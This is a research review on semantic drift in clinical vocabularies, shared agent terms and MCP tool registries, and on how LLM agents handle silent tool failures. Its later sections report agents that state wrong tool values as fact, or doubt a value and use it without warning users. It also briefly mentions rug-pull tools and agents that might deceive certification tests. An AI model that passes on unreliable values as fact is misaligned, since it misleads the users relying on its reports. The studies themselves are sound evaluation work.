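Under Cimino's rule of concept permanence, the owner of a vocabulary may rename a concept or mark it inactive but must never change its meaning. For example, the owner can rename "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker" if the entry has always meant that. Renaming "non-A-non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C" would break the rule, because a patient who received the first diagnosis in 1980 may not have had hepatitis C. Cimino also advised owners never to reuse a code for a different concept. The edition of SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* based on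 the January 2026 rules, a guide to the widely used clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT, still takes its headings from his requirements.

These measures can record changes an owner makes to an entry, but the meaning of J12.89 changed because the owner added another entry, J12.82. The owner did not have to deprecate J12.89 or rewrite its label. The official announcement, reproduced by Community Care of North Carolina (2021), introduces six additional codes, and a comparison of the two editions would also list J12.82 as an addition. Cimino counts simple addition among the good reasons to change a vocabulary, but additions also make catch-all terms drift. A checker should therefore review an entry when its neighbors change, especially if its label contains "other".

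The rules for using a code may also lie outside the vocabulary. HIA, a medical coding firm, told coders not to use the new code for COVID-19 screening, Z11.52, until the pandemic was over, a condition that does not appear in the code's title. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) said the same code replaced an older one from January 1. An agent with the right edition of the code list could still choose the wrong code if it had not read the current guidance.

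Checks can also miss changes in meaning that come from translations and local names. *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures*, a feasibility study, found that even translations supplied within SNOMED CT can be wrong and alter a concept's meaning. A check of identifiers will miss the difference because the identifier is the same in both languages.

### When is a changed concept still the same concept?

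To measure how much a concept has changed, a checker must first decide which later concept to compare it with. Wang and colleagues allow for two views, the first being that a concept persists through time while its meaning can change. Under the second, each concept exists only at one moment and is replaced by a similar one, so the checker looks for the closest match in the next version. A concept can split under this view, as when its label passes to one successor and most of its instances to another. Wang and colleagues tried both approaches on four kinds of vocabulary. Experts in three of the fields found some of the results useful, though Wang and colleagues do not present this as a formal evaluation.

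*On the Semantics of Concept Drift* (Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues) distinguishes a concept's core from its margins. A pig with three legs that lives in a castle is still a pig, but few people would call an animal a pig if it laid eggs. A concept drifts when only its marginal properties change, whereas a change to its core replaces it with a new concept. Experts have to decide what belongs to the core, so a similarity score can't determine whether a concept has drifted or been replaced.

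They also disagree with Wang and colleagues about extensions. Every birth or slaughter changes the set of living pigs without changing what "pig" means. A new government changes which people "the government" refers to, and a database should record that, but the concept stays the same. Membership matters more to the meaning of "European Union" because the member states partly define it.

If the core of J12.89 is "viral pneumonia without a more specific code", the concept stayed the same in 2021 and only its extension changed. If a hospital had come to treat it as the code for COVID-19 pneumonia, a different concept now has the same identifier. For an agent, the useful core is whatever its rule depends on. The sports desk's rule depended on "verified" implying a confirmed identity, so X's new policy replaced the concept for that rule, regardless of what else the new badge shared with the old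 one.

Fokkens and colleagues add that an owner may edit an entry because the world has changed or because the old entry was wrong. The edits can look identical, but if a company corrects a mistaken definition, someone may need to revisit every decision that relied on it. The earlier decisions can stand if the company is updating a definition that used to be right.

### Certifying a term that two agents share

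Agents also pass terms to each other that no vocabulary defines. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent telling another to "flag high-risk cases". If the sender means any case with a possible concern and the receiver flags only severe ones, the system misses cases and neither agent gets an error. Even copies of one model can interpret a term differently after separate updates or further training, or because their developers gave them different instructions.

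Their proposal draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. It compares how the agents use a term and does not require looking inside the models. In the terms above, it compares two extensions over a sample of cases. The procedure for each term is as follows.

1. Both agents judge the same events, such as posts that a moderator might see. Each answers that the term applies, that it does not, or that it is neutral.
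2. A public ledger stores every verdict with the event's identifier, so that an outsider can repeat the calculation.
3. The system counts the k events on which neither agent was neutral, and the c events among them on which the agents contradicted each other.
4. It calculates an upper limit u on the true contradiction rate, because the rate in a sample may be lower than the real one.
5. It certifies the term if u is no higher than a chosen threshold τ and if the agents were both decided often enough. For this it divides k by the number of events on which at least one was decided, and requires the result to reach a minimum.

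The agents then use only certified terms for decisions on which they need to agree. To detect semantic drift, the proposed system periodically retests each certified term on fresh events and withdraws the certificate if the term no longer passes.

The upper limit is the Wilson bound. With p = c/k,

u = [p + z²/(2k) + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k),

where z depends on the desired confidence. Suppose the agents contradict each other on 2 of 100 events. Schoenegger and colleagues use a one-sided bound, for which 95% confidence means z = 1.645. The top of the fraction is 0.020 + 0.014 + 0.027, or about 0.060, and the bottom is 1.027, which gives a bound of 5.9%. The more familiar two-sided 95% interval has z = 1.96 and an upper end of 7.0%. So agents that disagreed on 2% of the sample might really disagree on 6% or 7% of cases, and the term fails at a threshold of 5%.

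The term can pass with more evidence. With 3 contradictions in 150 events, the observed rate is still 2%, but the one-sided bound falls to 4.9%, which is under the 5% limit. Even a term with no contradictions needs at least 52 events to pass, which will exclude many rare terms.

Schoenegger and colleagues present the result as a guarantee that a certified term has at most a 5% probability of having a true contradiction rate above the threshold. But the Wilson bound is an approximation, so the probability can be slightly higher. For example, a term with a true contradiction rate just above 5% would go through 52 events without a contradiction about 7% of the time. The guarantee also applies to each term separately, so a large vocabulary will probably contain some terms that passed by chance.

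A larger gap is that the procedure does not count a contradiction when one agent applies "high-risk" to a case and the other is neutral. In the paper's simulations, both agents had to give a non-neutral verdict on only 10% of the events on which at least one did. Two agents could therefore differ on most cases and still earn a certificate, provided they rarely gave opposite answers.

### Tests of certification

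The simulations gave two agents six color terms and 1,000 events, 400 for certification and 600 for testing. The threshold was 5%. Random noise made 5% of the verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

| How the agents' meanings differed | Disagreement with all terms | Disagreement with certified terms | Terms certified, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, apart from noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
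| On some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| At random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Certification kept disagreement near 2% throughout, but it was strict. The agents in the top row gave every term the same meaning and still lost more than a third of their terms on average, because noise alone made them contradict each other about 2% of the time. That is too often to pass at 5% with a sample of about 100. In the bottom row, 95 of 100 runs certified nothing, so the 96% reduction in disagreement that Schoenegger and colleagues report for this condition comes from the other five runs, where the agents still had certified terms to use.

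In a further simulation, the researchers changed what one agent meant by a term partway through. Without recertification, disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. That average is still under 5%, so a check on the vocabulary as a whole could have missed the problem. Recertification tested each term separately, removed the one that had drifted and brought disagreement back to about 2%. The average number of certified terms fell from 4.4 to 3.5, then recovered to 4.0 when one agent adopted the meaning used by the agent that had given more definite verdicts in the past. Schoenegger and colleagues describe this adoption step as only a sketch.

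They also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to moderate content in different ways. At a threshold of 6%, two of six terms passed: "benign", with no contradictions, and "sensitive", with 2%. Disagreement fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with these two. The test used only 50 events, so two terms allow at most 100 comparisons, and 2.6% represents at most two contradictions. The moderators also lost most of their vocabulary, since they could no longer rely on "harmful", "misleading", "spam" or "escalate".

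The procedure tests single terms, so two agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" and still differ on "high-risk". It also assumes that agents answer honestly during the test. Schoenegger and colleagues thought current models probably could not plan the deception needed to cheat, but recommended unannounced tests as models improve.

### Agreement on an outdated meaning

A certificate shows that two agents use a term the same way, but both can be wrong. Suppose the sports desk has one agent that checks sources and another that publishes, and both learned that a "verified" account has passed an identity check. They review 100 accounts and agree every time on whether the holder's identity is confirmed. With no contradictions, the bound is 2.6% and the term passes easily. It will pass again on new accounts every month, because both agents make the same mistake about every impostor who buys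 a badge. Agents built on the same model are especially likely to share an outdated belief.

A comparison with an outside reference could reveal the error. The desk could ask a person who knows X's current policy to judge the same accounts, then count how often each agent contradicts that person. The Wilson formula would then give an upper limit on each agent's error rate, assuming the person's judgments are right. Someone would have to keep making these judgments, which takes much more work than letting two agents check each other.

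### Tying tool arguments to an ontology

A factory's ontology can serve as such a reference for the identifiers in tool calls. Grama Chethan, who works at Siemens, tried this after an agent that analyzed manufacturing data gave a confident wrong answer (*The Semantic Training Gap*, 2026). Someone had asked the agent about quality problems at the bonding station. It searched for `BOND-1`, but the station's identifier was `S4`. The search found nothing, and the agent reported that the station had no problems, although it had the most reported defects on the line that week.

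Chethan observed other failures in a separate multi-agent system. One access point offered four tools while another offered none, so the same question could get different answers. Nothing ensured that agents worked from the same version of the factory's definitions. Agents could also write "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area" for the same station, though only "S1" was in the ontology. Chethan calls the resulting divergence between agents semantic drift, but the paper does not measure how it developed over time.

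The proposed remedy is an ontology, a file that lists the factory's stations, products, types of defect and required certifications, and the links between them. Before a tool runs, the system looks up every identifier in the call. If the agent has written `BOND-1`, the system rejects the call and returns the valid options, so the agent can try again with `S4`. After a successful lookup, the system adds context, such as the defects that can occur at that station, and marks the result with the version of the ontology it used. All agents in a session have to use the same version.

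Chethan tested the lookup on Qwen3-32B with 72 ordinary questions about six simulated workplaces, from aircraft manufacturing to a warehouse. When the model could write any text as an identifier, it invented one in 31 of the 72 cases (43%). When the tool offered a fixed list of identifiers from the ontology, the model invented none, and all 72 results were correct.

The paper is inconsistent about what happened without the list. In the text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers produced empty results and the other four caused errors. In the results table, 27 empty results come from valid queries, and the figures add up to 72 only if this group is counted separately from the invented identifiers. Both accounts have 31 invented identifiers, but the number of valid queries that failed is unclear.

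The drop to zero also follows partly from the system's design, which rejects any identifier that is not on the list. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of valid options would probably have prevented most of the errors without the rest of the ontology. The experiment did not test this or compare the method with giving the model the relevant documents or a few examples. The same team wrote all six ontologies, five of which had only six stations, and the simulated data came from the same files. In an old factory with undocumented names, engineers would first have to work out the right ontology.

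For semantic drift, the more serious limit is that a valid identifier can change its meaning. The lookup accepts `S4` in both the aircraft ontology, where it is the bonding station, and the pharmaceutical one, where it is the machine that presses tablets. If a factory moved bonding elsewhere and gave `S4` to another station, a saved call for `S4` would still pass but return the wrong station's defects. Cimino's rule against reusing codes would prevent this if the factory followed it. The version mark could alert a later reader, but only if someone had updated the ontology after the move. Otherwise every call would pass the lookup and carry the latest version number, even though the ontology was out of date.

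## How often do the tools that agents use change after adoption?

A factory controls its own ontology, so its staff can at least find out when `S4` has changed. But most tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) belong to outside owners, who can revise them without telling the people whose agents use them. Two studies measured how often owners revise their entries in the official MCP registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared all the versions that publishers had entered and found that 51.1% of servers with several versions had changed what they advertise. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. The two figures cover different groups of servers over different periods, and neither measures how often the tools' behavior changes.

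### What changed between versions

Every edit to a registry entry requires a new version, so the registry keeps a good record of edits. The Model Context Protocol documentation explains how to number a version that changes only the registry entry and not the software.

Kraishan copied the whole registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Only 8,900 servers had more than one version and could therefore show a change. For these, Kraishan compared each version's description, installable software packages, and remote server web addresses with those of the next version. The table below shows the most common changes, and a server can appear in several rows.

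| Change | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Added package | 991 | 11.1% |
| Added remote address | 924 | 10.4% |
| Removed package | 840 | 9.4% |
| Removed remote address | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address on a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change "silent semantic" if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes, and reports at least one such change for 3,612 of the 8,900 servers (40.6%). This category is much broader than silent change as defined earlier, because it includes every rewritten description. A publisher who replaces "Get current weather information" with "Current weather for any city" has made a "silent semantic" change, even though the tool does what it did before. About nine in ten of the 3,612 servers had a rewritten description. Kraishan did not check whether the new descriptions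 meant anything different, so the 40.6% does not measure how often meaning changed.

A model chooses a tool by reading the definitions that the server sends, not the registry's description, which is a blurb of at most 100 characters about the whole server. None of the 72,606 registry records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. An owner can therefore rename an argument or rewrite a tool's instructions without leaving any trace in the registry, and nobody can use the registry to look up the earlier definition.

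The study's 21,643 servers have 72,606 versions between them, which should give 50,963 pairs of consecutive versions. Kraishan reports comparing 37,160, and the difference is hard to explain. If the missing pairs also contain changes, the true share of changed servers could be higher than 51.1%.

The 370 servers that moved to a different host kept their names in the registry. Kraishan treats such a move as the closest visible sign of a rug pull, in which a tool that has gained trust starts to behave harmfully, but thinks that most of the moves were routine. A client that looks up the address by name each time will reach the new host without any notice, while one that saved the old address will keep calling it and may get an error. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports three servers whose old addresses had begun to refuse requests without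 a login.

### Silent changes and security weaknesses

Kraishan also tested whether servers with silent changes are less secure. A program searched the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, such as accepting connections from anyone without a login. Among the 6,699 servers with both code and several versions available, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). This odds ratio is larger than the matching ratio of percentages. If 8% of the other servers had such a finding, about 20% of the changed servers would.

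The link does not mean that the changes introduced the weaknesses. Kraishan thinks both come from immature development practices. Program size may also explain some of the link. In a separate analysis, servers with more code and older repositories had more high-severity findings, and Kraishan did not adjust the 2.96 figure for either. The scanner also makes many mistakes. Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand, and only 56% were real.

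Since most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, the result mainly links frequent editing to weak code and is not evidence of attacks. The scanner found no hidden instructions to the model in the tool descriptions of any of the 14,353 servers, though it would miss disguised ones. Checking for rewritten descriptions may still be an easy way to decide which servers to inspect first.

### How quickly entries change

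Bharti used 120 copies of the registry, taken up to six times a day between April 30 and July 28, 2026. Over that period, the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. For each server, Bharti computed one hash of the whole entry and another of the description alone. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes. Bharti then counted how many of the servers present on a given date had changed by a later date.

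| Time elapsed | Entries that changed | Descriptions that changed | Entries expected from the daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% | 35.8% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% | 58.7% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% | 73.1% |

The 30-day figure for entries is the most reliable, since three separate 30-day periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figures depend on servers from the first few days, when the registry was much smaller.

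Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow across at least ten intervals between copies, 75.2% kept the same entry throughout. The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes, and the top 1% accounted for 27%.

New servers changed more often than established ones. Bharti followed a group of 5,594 servers from their arrival through their tenth week. The rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth, where one server-day is one server observed for one day. The version records fit this pattern. Among the servers that changed at all, Kraishan found a median time to first change of zero days. Many publishers probably notice a mistake as soon as their entry is public. A developer who adopts a server on its first day can therefore expect more edits than one who adopts a server listed for months.

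### Why the daily rate overstates the share that changes

On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. It is tempting to treat this as the chance that any given entry changes, and to compound it over a month:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%.

This is three times the share that Bharti measured, and over 89 days the same calculation gives almost four times the measured share. The calculation overestimates because it assumes that each day's changes are spread evenly over all the servers, while in the registry the same few servers change repeatedly.

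Suppose five of 100 servers each have a 20% chance of changing on any day, and the other 95 never change. On average, one server changes per day, a daily rate of 1%. Compounding that rate over 30 days gives an estimate that 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, of the servers will have changed at least once. But only five can change, and all five almost certainly will have by then, so the real share is 5%.

More generally, if server i changes with probability r_i each day, the expected share of n servers that have changed after N days is

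1 − (1/n) Σ (1 − r_i)ᴺ.

Compounding replaces every r_i with the average rate. For periods longer than a day, (1 − r)ᴺ is a convex function of r, so its average over unequal rates is larger than its value at the average rate. The expression above is therefore smaller than the compounded figure unless every server has the same rate.

Publication dates can give a misleading estimate of how often servers change after adoption. Bharti found that 36.7% of servers had a current version less than 30 days old, very close to the compounded 35.8%. But this group includes servers that had only just joined the registry, and its size doesn't show how many of the servers a user adopted a month ago have changed since. Bharti's first analysis relied on these dates and produced a plausible but wrong result, because the registry resets the date with every new version.

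### Comparing the two studies

The largest difference between the headline figures comes from their denominators. Kraishan's 51.1% excludes the 12,743 servers with a single version, while Bharti's figures include such servers. Single-version servers could not have changed their entries, so Kraishan's figure falls to 21.0% when all 21,643 servers are counted.

| | Kraishan | Bharti |
|---|---|---|
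| Period | Up to 11 months of versions | 89 days of copies |
| What counts as a change | A difference in the description, packages or remote addresses | A difference anywhere in the entry |
| Servers that changed | 51.1% of those with several versions; 21.0% of all | 11.9% within 30 days; 24.8% at some point in the 89 days |
| Servers with a new description | 36.4% of those with several versions; 15.0% of all | 3.3% within 30 days; 6.9% within 89 days |

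The shares of 21.0% and 24.8% are close partly by coincidence. Kraishan's longer period should raise the first figure. Bharti's broader definition should raise the second, because it would count a new version that differs only in its version number as a change, while Kraishan's would not.

Changes to descriptions are easier to compare, because both researchers count any edit to the text. Kraishan's 15.0% is about twice Bharti's 89-day figure. Kraishan's longer period explains some of the difference, and early edits to new entries probably explain more. Kraishan had every published version, including those that lasted only minutes. Bharti's copies were hours apart, so if a publisher entered a description and corrected it between two copies, Bharti would have seen no change.

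Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers on July 14 and 24,135 on August 22, so many of the servers in Kraishan's August copy were only weeks old and had had little time to publish a second version. A recount of the same servers a year later would probably find that a larger share had changed.

Neither study weighted servers by how much agents use them. The median server in Kraishan's scan had one star on GitHub, the site where most publishers keep their code, and many entries may not work at all. Afsar picked 400 locally installed servers at random and tried to start each one once, without supplying credentials. Of these, 195 (48.8%) started properly, 53 needed credentials, and 150 failed. An abandoned server's entry will not change, so it counts toward the three quarters that stayed the same. The servers that agents depend on are more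 likely to have active owners, so they may change more often than the registry as a whole.

### Deciding what to recheck

A company that reviews servers before its agents may use them cannot repeat every review every day. One shortcut is to recheck the servers that have changed most often. Bharti tested this shortcut on descriptions in three steps.

1. Count how often each server's description changed in the first 44 days.
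2. Rank the servers by this count and select the top 5% for rechecking.
3. Take the servers whose descriptions changed in the remaining days, and count how many of them are among those selected.

The selected 5% of servers included 19.3% of the servers that already existed at the time of the ranking and later changed their descriptions. This rose to 21.5% when Bharti used the first 60 days for the ranking. A random 5% of servers would include about 5% of them on average, so the ranking is about four times better than chance, but it still misses about four in five.

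Past changes help predict future ones. When Bharti split the 89 days in half, 13.8% of the servers that had changed their descriptions in the first half also changed them in the second, compared with 2.8% of the others. But only 613 of 12,193 servers (5.0%) changed their descriptions in the first 44 days, so filling a 5% budget takes almost all of them.

A rough calculation with these rates gives nearly the same result. Of 1,000 servers, 50 have changed their descriptions before and 950 have not. About 7 of the 50 and 27 of the 950 will change next. Rechecking all 50 therefore finds about 7 of the 34 changes, or 21%. A larger budget would add only servers with no recorded change, which all rank equally.

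The selection also cannot include servers that did not exist when Bharti made it. These accounted for about half of the servers whose descriptions changed in the test period, so the selection caught only 9% to 12% of all the servers that changed. This gap is serious because new servers are the most likely to change.

Bharti recommends storing a hash of the description with each review and repeating the review whenever the hash changes. In the last 30 days of the study, this would have meant about 39 reviews a day. An earlier version of the paper estimated about 20 a day, based on the 3.3% of descriptions that change in a month. But that percentage leaves out servers that arrive during the month and counts each server once, however often its owner edits the description.

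The second part of the recommendation is a regular review of the whole registry, which also covers new servers and anything the first check missed. Reviewing N servers every C days takes N/C reviews a day. For 18,966 servers, that is about 2,700 a day for a weekly cycle or 630 for a monthly one. The registry has since grown, and Wang and colleagues counted 49,562 records on October 24. At that size, a full review would take about 7,100 checks a day for a weekly cycle or 1,650 for a monthly one. If descriptions still change at the same rate per server, there would now be about 100 changes a day. A company whose agents use only a few dozen servers would have very little to review.

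Bharti runs a commercial scanner for MCP servers and found that it needed both measures. Of its 18,543 stored verdicts, 747 (4.0%) applied to descriptions that publishers had replaced. In 368 of these cases, the description changed after the scanner judged it. In the other 379, the description had already changed, but the scanner was using an outdated copy of the registry. Outsiders cannot check these counts because Bharti has not released the verdicts, but the data behind the ranking test are public.

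### Changes outside the registry

Neither Kraishan nor Bharti called any tools, so their figures leave out changes in live behavior. If the owner of `get_weather` switched its readings to Fahrenheit without changing the registry entry, Bharti would count the server among the stable 75.2%. Rechecking the tool only when its description changed would also miss the switch, because the description would stay the same.

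A server can stop working while its entry stays the same. Wang and colleagues sent simple requests to 1,000 remote servers in October and again a month later, without calling their tools. In the second round, 984 entries still listed the same address, but 86 of the 626 servers that had given a usable answer in October no longer did. Of those 86, 78 had kept their listed address. A failure at a single host accounts for 46 of the 86, so the monthly rate is uncertain. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports much faster turnover among servers found by scanning the internet, with 193 of 464 unreachable three days later. Many of these may have been temporary installations that no agent was meant to rely on.

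Published software is a better source on tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The sample favors frequently updated projects, averaging 18 versions per server compared with about three in the registry. A tool may also count as modified when only its description was reworded.

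Small changes in what a tool does can matter. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, ran the same calls on different releases of several servers. If an agent asks GitHub's server to create a code repository without specifying whether it should be private, version 1.3 creates a public one and version 1.4 creates a private one. GitHub also changed the tool's definition, so comparing the definitions would reveal a difference. But two releases of a server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, behaved differently even though the relevant definition was the same. The older release treated one argument as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the call.

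In the Git case, the newer release fixed a security flaw, so a silent change can be an improvement. Kim and Kang chose their cases to demonstrate the problem, so their results do not show how common it is. The closest available figure comes from *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They repeated test calls to 59 tools over eleven weeks, and seven gave different responses even though the software versions stayed the same.

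## Do agents notice when a source no longer means what it did?

If nobody announces a change in a tool, the agent that calls it may be the last one able to notice. In experiments, agents usually notice when a tool returns an error. They miss plausible wrong values much more often, and they sometimes pass on a value they have just questioned. Most of these experiments use tool outputs that researchers altered on purpose, which only approximate a real change of meaning.

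### Errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared the two kinds of failure on the same tasks. The study used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a common test of tool use with simulated services such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading account. During a task, a program interfered with one tool call in one of four ways:

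- The call timed out.
- The tool was no longer available.
- The tool rejected an argument, as if its owner had renamed a parameter.
- The call succeeded, but the program altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or removing an item from a list.

Only the altered result came without an error message. The six models formed three pairs, each with a standard version and a reasoning version, which writes out its thinking before it answers: Claude Haiku 4.5 without and with thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3. They ran 1,920 trials in total, including some with no fault. Another language model then read what the agent wrote after the tool's result and judged whether the agent had treated that result as a problem.

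| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |

Detection rates for the three kinds of error were within half a point of each other, although each kind needs a different remedy. Agents seem to respond more to the error message than to what has gone wrong.

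The 58.8% overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also complained about 26.8% of correct results. If they would have complained in the same share of wrong-value trials even had the value been correct, the wrong value prompted a complaint in about 44% of the remaining trials ((58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8)). The same calculation gives 88% for errors. The judge could see only what the agent wrote, so an agent that had doubts but didn't mention them counted as not noticing. On 92 trials that a person also labeled, the two agreed 86% of the time.

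Other tests had similar results. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents reused a returned value in 42.2% of their follow-up steps after a silent failure, and never after an explicit error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on tasks with real files and databases. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the system denied permission to read the data, 15.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer and 78.1% ended with the agent admitting that it had failed.

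Those two faults differ in more than the content the agent sees, so Kaynar and colleagues also kept the fault at the same point in the task and changed only the content. Partial data led to a wrong answer in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for a message that the data was unavailable.

### What run-to-run variation hides

Kraishan also measured recovery, counting a run as recovered if the simulated services ended in the same state as in a fault-free run of the same model. Because language models vary from run to run, even two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. The recovery rate was 60.4% after a wrong value, 59.6% after a timeout and 59.2% after a renamed parameter, all too close to 63.3% to show a clear effect. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

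Wrong values can still cause harm in trials that count as recoveries. If an agent reads the wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the trial counts as a recovery because the agent has changed nothing in the simulated bank.

The study also does not establish that noticing a fault helps agents recover from it. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they did not. These totals combine different types of fault, and wrong values were both the hardest to notice and among the easiest to recover from. Within the same type of fault, agents recovered somewhat more often when they noticed it, but part of that difference is due to differences between the models.

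### Doubting a value and using it anyway

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and rewrote its results to support a wrong answer. The models included Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each wrong answer was a real value that used to be correct or was easy to confuse with the correct one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The agents gave the wrong answer in 68.0% of all cases, and in 56.4% of cases where the model had answered correctly without the tool.

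The agents often expressed doubt about wrong values but rarely warned the user. In arithmetic tasks with a tool that returned altered numbers, two Qwen3 reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs where they went on to give the wrong number. Across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of final answers that repeated a wrong value warned the user about it.

Six models adopted 40.2% of the altered results when the code tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The comparison isn't exact because the two conditions also differed in which tools the agent could use.

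A warning from outside the model may not be enough either. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents to count catalog records that met two or three conditions. The catalog's software had a fault, such as ignoring one condition, and returned a wrong count without reporting an error. Seven open models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120b, reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs.

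The team then added a check to the harness, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls. The results depended heavily on how the harness handled a failed check.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn the agent and allow it to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% |

Allowing models to give no answer helped some far more than others, and between 0% and 59% of answers were still wrong, depending on the model. Withholding the count worked for every model, but it mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. One of the faults affected the extra queries that the check sends to the catalog, so the check could reject a correct count.

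### Does more reasoning or an instruction to check help?

In Kraishan's comparison, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their standard counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and their recovery rate was not reliably different. Qwen3 accounts for much of the difference in noticing, with a gap of 16.6 points. The gap was smaller for Claude and not statistically significant for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text that never ran. Three pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning models in general notice faults less often.

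Kaynar and colleagues found that reasoning helped. When they stopped their four agents from writing out their reasoning, the share of runs ending in a wrong answer stated as fact rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The two studies are compatible because Kraishan counted the doubts an agent expressed, while Kaynar and colleagues counted wrong answers, and a reasoning model could correct a value without commenting on it. Kraishan also compared two versions of a model, whereas Kaynar and colleagues ran the same agents with and without written reasoning.

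Asking agents to be careful had little effect on silent failures. Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, which reduced wrong answers overall but not when the data was incomplete. An agent that treats the data as complete has no reason to apply the instruction. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a prompt to verify conflicting results worked somewhat better, lowering the use of wrong values from 75.4% to 70.0% in search and from 40.2% to 30.4% in arithmetic.

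In *When Tools Lie*, a study of 31 mathematics problems, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) found that requiring models to check their answers worked much better than making checks optional. With one altered tool result per problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. When the system returned each first answer and told the model to check it, both models solved every problem. With an optional checking tool, accuracy was between 79% and 85%, mainly because the models often did not check.

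However, these problems were easy enough to solve again without the tool, and the fault occurred only once. In 11 of the 55 trials with a compulsory check, the agent got the correct value by repeating the same call. After a real change of meaning, a second call would return the same kind of value as the first.

### From altered values to changed meanings

Agents may notice changed meanings less often than the 58.8% measured for altered values, for two reasons. First, an altered value is wrong under any definition, but after a change of meaning, such as the switch of `get_weather` to Fahrenheit, the value can be correct under the new definition and wrong only under the one the agent is using. Second, an altered value may conflict with something the agent saw earlier in the task, such as a longer list, while a tool that changed before the task began can give consistent answers throughout. However,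 a source's owner may document a change of meaning, and the agent could then check the documentation.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) came closer to testing meaning. Agents running on GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3.6-35B analyzed small data tables while a program altered what their tools returned but left the tables unchanged. The agents still answered correctly in 96% of tasks when the program swapped the meanings of two columns, but in 65% when it supplied outdated descriptions of the data, 59% when it attached a result to the wrong item, and 50% when it multiplied a number by some factor.

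The 96% is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. The tables in these tests of meaning had only three to six rows, the program altered one result per run, and the rates include runs in which no altered result reached the agent. In a separate test on 24 tasks, success depended on whether the evidence the agent found when it checked was correct. With correct evidence, a second attempt succeeded in 48 of 48 runs and a review of the first attempt in 47 of 48. When the later evidence was wrong too, neither ever succeeded. If two columns have really changed meaning and every page describing them is stale, an agent that checks those pages again will confirm its mistake.

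*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents receiving misleading tool results throughout a task could do worse than agents that received no results.

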